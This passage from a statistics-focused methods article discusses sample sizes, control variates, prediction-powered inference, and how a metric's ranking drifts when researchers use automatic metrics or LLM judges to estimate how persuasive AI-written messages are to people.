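| Messages per model | Readers per message | Standard error of a model's average | Within-model correlation of a perfect message scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 1 | 0.51 | 0.15 |
| 40 | 40 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
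| 16 | 100 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 400 | 1.58 | 0.95 |

Assigning one reader to each message gives the most precise model averages. It is also the best way to test whether a message scorer works at all, although the resulting correlation looks small. A scorer whose true correlation with message effects is 0.3 would show a within-model correlation of only 0.044. But with fifteen models and 24,000 messages, the standard error is about 0.006, so the correlation is clearly above zero. With four messages per model, the expected correlation is 0.28, but the standard error is 0.15.

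The drawback is that 0.044 could come from a fairly good scorer and noisy readers or from a bad scorer and consistent readers. Researchers need many people to read some of the messages to tell which, so they could show a small subset to several hundred people and give the rest one reader each. Wei describes a similar procedure for translation. Researchers first collect about 100 ratings for each of a few translations, use these to work out how many ratings give a stable average, and then collect that number for each of the rest.

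Researchers can also use a pilot to set the total sample size. Dementaviciute and colleagues first ran each method on five models with twenty items each. From the variance between and within models, they calculated how many items would give a reliability of 0.90, and multiplied that number by 1.5 where their budget allowed. With the variances in the earlier invented example (4 between models and 409 within them), this rule gives 920 people per model, or 1,380 with the margin. If the standard deviation between models were 1 point instead of 2, the rule would give about 3,700 people per model before the margin.

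Researchers then randomly assign each person to a model, a topic and a message, or to the control group. All the models should cover the same topics, so that no model benefits from having easier ones. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) found that comparing translation systems on the same sentences was generally more precise than using different sentences for each system.

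### What to report

Researchers should report the model-level and within-model correlations separately, each with a confidence interval, and report calibration as a third figure. Wei and Jia recommend pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs of systems that the metric and people put in the same order, because one unusually good or bad system can inflate an ordinary correlation. They also advise researchers to state the highest accuracy that noise in the human data allows. In their translation data, even a metric that ranked every pair correctly would have seemed wrong on 4.7% of them.

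For closely matched models, this upper limit can be much lower. If two models are 1 point apart and 1,600 people read messages from each, the human results have the right order 92% of the time. A metric that orders 84% of such pairs correctly would agree with the human results on 79% of them. With 200 people per model, it would agree on 63%, and even a perfect metric would agree on only 69%.

Because ROUGE's agreement with people disappeared on pairs of models with close scores, Deutsch and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for pairs with different gaps in score. Developers would care most about pairs that are about as close as consecutive releases. Fifteen models form 105 pairs, so the closest fifth contains only 21. Even if those pairs were independent, a metric would have to order more than about 71% of them correctly to do significantly better than chance. Researchers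 will usually have to combine several studies to learn how well a metric orders close models.

Deutsch and colleagues also suggest scoring every available text with the metric, including those that people haven't judged. In their summarisation data, this narrowed the confidence intervals for the correlations by 51% on average in one dataset and 16% in the other.

To test whether a metric can choose messages more directly than with a correlation, researchers can randomly assign people to read either messages the metric selected or messages picked at random from the same model. If selection adds 1.5 points, 2,800 people per group are enough to detect it. Testing whether the metric can match messages to individual people requires comparing the message it picks for each reader with the message it rates best for everyone. If matching adds only 0.43 points, the combined gain from personalisation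 in the 2025 experiments, each group would need about 34,000 people.

### When a biased metric beats a small human study

Suppose one model is truly 1 point more persuasive than another, and 200 people read messages from each. The measured gap has a standard error of 2 points (20 × √(2/200)), so the study ranks the models correctly with probability Φ(1/2), or 69%. A metric with no random noise may still be biased towards some models. If its error in the gap averages zero across pairs of models, with a standard deviation of 1 point, it ranks these two correctly with probability Φ(1/1), or 84%.

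In general, if the bias in the gap has a standard deviation of *b*, the metric is more accurate than the human study when:

$$n < \frac{2\sigma^2}{b^2}$$

The true gap doesn't appear in this formula, because a smaller gap makes both methods less accurate.

| Standard deviation of the metric's bias in the gap | 1-point gaps ordered correctly | People per model for the same accuracy |
|---|---|---|
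| 0.5 | 98% | 3,200 |
| 1 | 84% | 800 |
| 2 | 69% | 200 |
| 4 | 60% | 50 |

Wei and Jia describe a translation competition in which the first round of human ratings conflicted with most metrics on two systems. A second round supported the metrics.

Repeating a human study averages out its noise, but the metric gets the same 16% of pairs wrong every time. In *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) simulated pooling LLM judges as if all were equally reliable. As the number of comparisons grew, the confidence intervals shrank around biased estimates and contained the true values less often.

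The same problem affects the argument that simulated people make studies more powerful. Going from 100 real people to 1,000 simulated ones raises the chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations from 52% to over 99.9%, according to the formula in *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026). This calculation covers only sampling noise. If the simulated people show an effect that real people don't, a larger sample makes the false result almost certain.

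A developer who wants to rely on a metric's advantage over a small study also has to know *b*, and only a large study can measure it. A bias of 1 point in the gap between two models corresponds to an error of about 0.7 points in each model's score. With 200 people per model, the human averages have a standard error of 1.4 points, which is twice that error. With 1,600 people per model, the standard error falls to 0.5 points.

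### Combining metric scores with human data

Researchers can also use a metric to make a human study more precise without adding the metric's bias. Suppose 400 people each read a different message from one model, and their opinions move by 9.0 points on average. Those 400 messages have an average metric score of 7.4, but 10,000 messages from the same model average 7.0. The participants happened to read slightly better messages than usual, so 9.0 is probably a little too high. If opinions move half a point more, on average, for each extra point of metric score, the corrected estimate is 9.0 − 0.5 × (7.4 − 7.0) = 8.8.

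Statisticians call this the method of control variates:

$$\hat\mu = \bar y_n - \beta\,(\bar x_n - \bar x_{\text{all}})$$

Here ȳ<sub>n</sub> is the average human outcome, x̄<sub>n</sub> is the average score of the messages that people read, x̄<sub>all</sub> is the average score of all scored messages, and β is the effect per point of score. A metric that scores every message 3 points too high raises both x̄<sub>n</sub> and x̄<sub>all</sub> by 3, so the bias cancels.

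With the best choice of β, the variance falls by this share:

$$\text{variance saved} = r^2 \times \frac{U}{n+U}$$

Here *r* is the correlation between the metric's scores and individual people's outcomes within one model, *n* is the number of messages that people read, and *U* is the number of extra messages that only the metric scored. The variance therefore falls by a fraction of at most *r*², or half that if *U* equals *n*. Since variance is inversely proportional to sample size, the study can drop the same fraction of its participants without losing precision.

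In *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018) combined an automatic metric with human judgments to get an unbiased estimate of a system's quality. They proved that no other unbiased method using the same metric has a lower worst-case variance. When they applied their method to summaries and answers to questions, it reduced the cost of human judgments by only 7% to 13%. Halving the cost would require a correlation of 0.71 between the metric and human judgments, even if the judgments contained no noise.

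Noise is a much bigger obstacle in measuring persuasion than in judging text quality. In Chaganty and colleagues' data, the variance between people judging the same text was 0.36 to 1.23 times the variance in the texts' true quality. In the invented persuasion example, the ratio is 400 to 9, or about 44, so even a perfect message scorer would reduce the number of participants needed by only 2%.

In PUPPET, GPT-4o's persuasiveness rating correlated at 0.137 with the size of belief shifts, and its forecasts of those shifts correlated at 0.46. Detecting a 1-point gap between models takes about 6,300 people per model. If the metrics predicted effects as well as they did in PUPPET, the rating would reduce that number by at most 2%, or about 120 people, and the forecasts would reduce it by up to 21%, or about 1,300 people.

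In practice, researchers mostly can't get the larger saving. Those forecasts used the participant's replies and initial rating, so the extra conversations would need people too, and skipping the final rating after a nine-minute conversation would save little time. Researchers can't just substitute simulated conversations, because the metric's average over these may differ from its average over real ones, and the bias would no longer cancel. They could instead simulate a conversation for every real participant and for many extra profiles drawn from the same population. That would keep the estimate unbiased, but the saving would depend on how well each simulated outcome predicts the real person's outcome.

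Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues developed a more general method in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) that also covers quantities such as medians and regression coefficients. Its confidence intervals are valid however inaccurate the predictions are. The original version could be less precise than human data alone when the predictions were poor, so *PPI++* (2023) adjusts the weight given to them. Gao and colleagues adapted the approach to comparing systems and noted that even a metric with a negative correlation saves some human work, because the saving depends on the correlation squared. Hullman and colleagues warn that the gains may be modest when human behaviour varies a lot.

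None of these methods benefits from a metric's ability to rank models. If a metric gives every message the true average effect of the model that wrote it, it ranks the models perfectly. But x̄<sub>n</sub> and x̄<sub>all</sub> are then always equal, so the correction is zero and the human study needs as many people as it would without the metric.

A ranking metric becomes useful only if researchers accept some risk of bias. In the example with a true gap of 1 point, they could average the human gap and the metric's gap, weighting each by the inverse of its error variance. The human result would get 20% of the weight and the metric 80%. The combination would order the models correctly 87% of the time, compared with 69% for the human result alone and 84% for the metric alone. But this assumes that the metric's errors on new models are about as large as its errors on the models in the validation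 study.

### How a validated ranking decays

That assumption becomes less reliable as training methods change. *LLMs Judging LLMs* shows that if a judge's errors can differ freely from model to model, its scores alone generally can't determine the true ranking. A validation study can show that the errors were similar enough among the models it tested, but a later model might write in a style that the judge overrates, or refuse tasks that earlier models accepted.

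The danger is greater if developers optimise for the metric. Chaganty and colleagues cite a summarisation competition in which developers tuned their systems until the systems' ROUGE scores were indistinguishable from those of human-written summaries, although human ratings of the systems had hardly improved.

In the earlier example of choosing the best of 12 messages, a scorer that correlated at 0.3 with the true effects raised the average effect by 1.5 points. If its scores also have a standard deviation of 3 points, the average score rises by 1.63 × 3 = 4.9 points, so the metric overrates this model by 3.4 points. The metric would rank the model above a rival that was 3 points more persuasive before the selection and is still 1.5 points more persuasive after it. A developer could cause the same problem unintentionally by training a model on feedback from a judge that resembles the metric.

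Periodic measurements in people can detect such changes. Each study should include a new model and an older, previously measured one. Measuring the older model again shows whether a change in participants or topics has made persuasion easier or harder, which could otherwise look like an error in the metric. Developers can withdraw old models, so researchers should keep the older model's messages or choose a model they can run themselves.

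The check compares the gap between the models measured in people with the gap the metric predicted. If the metric's usual error in the gap has a standard deviation of 1 point and the study has 1,600 people per model, the difference between the two gaps normally has a standard deviation of 1.2 points. A difference of more than two standard deviations, or 2.4 points, would suggest that something has changed. This rule would detect the 3.4-point error above about 79% of the time, but only 33% of the time with 200 people per model. Detecting a smaller, constant error of 1 point would take about twelve checks with 1,600 people per model, even if the results were independent.

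Researchers need to run these studies on some randomly chosen releases that the metric rates as unremarkable, as well as on those it flags. If they tested only the flagged releases, they would find the metric's false alarms but never its misses.
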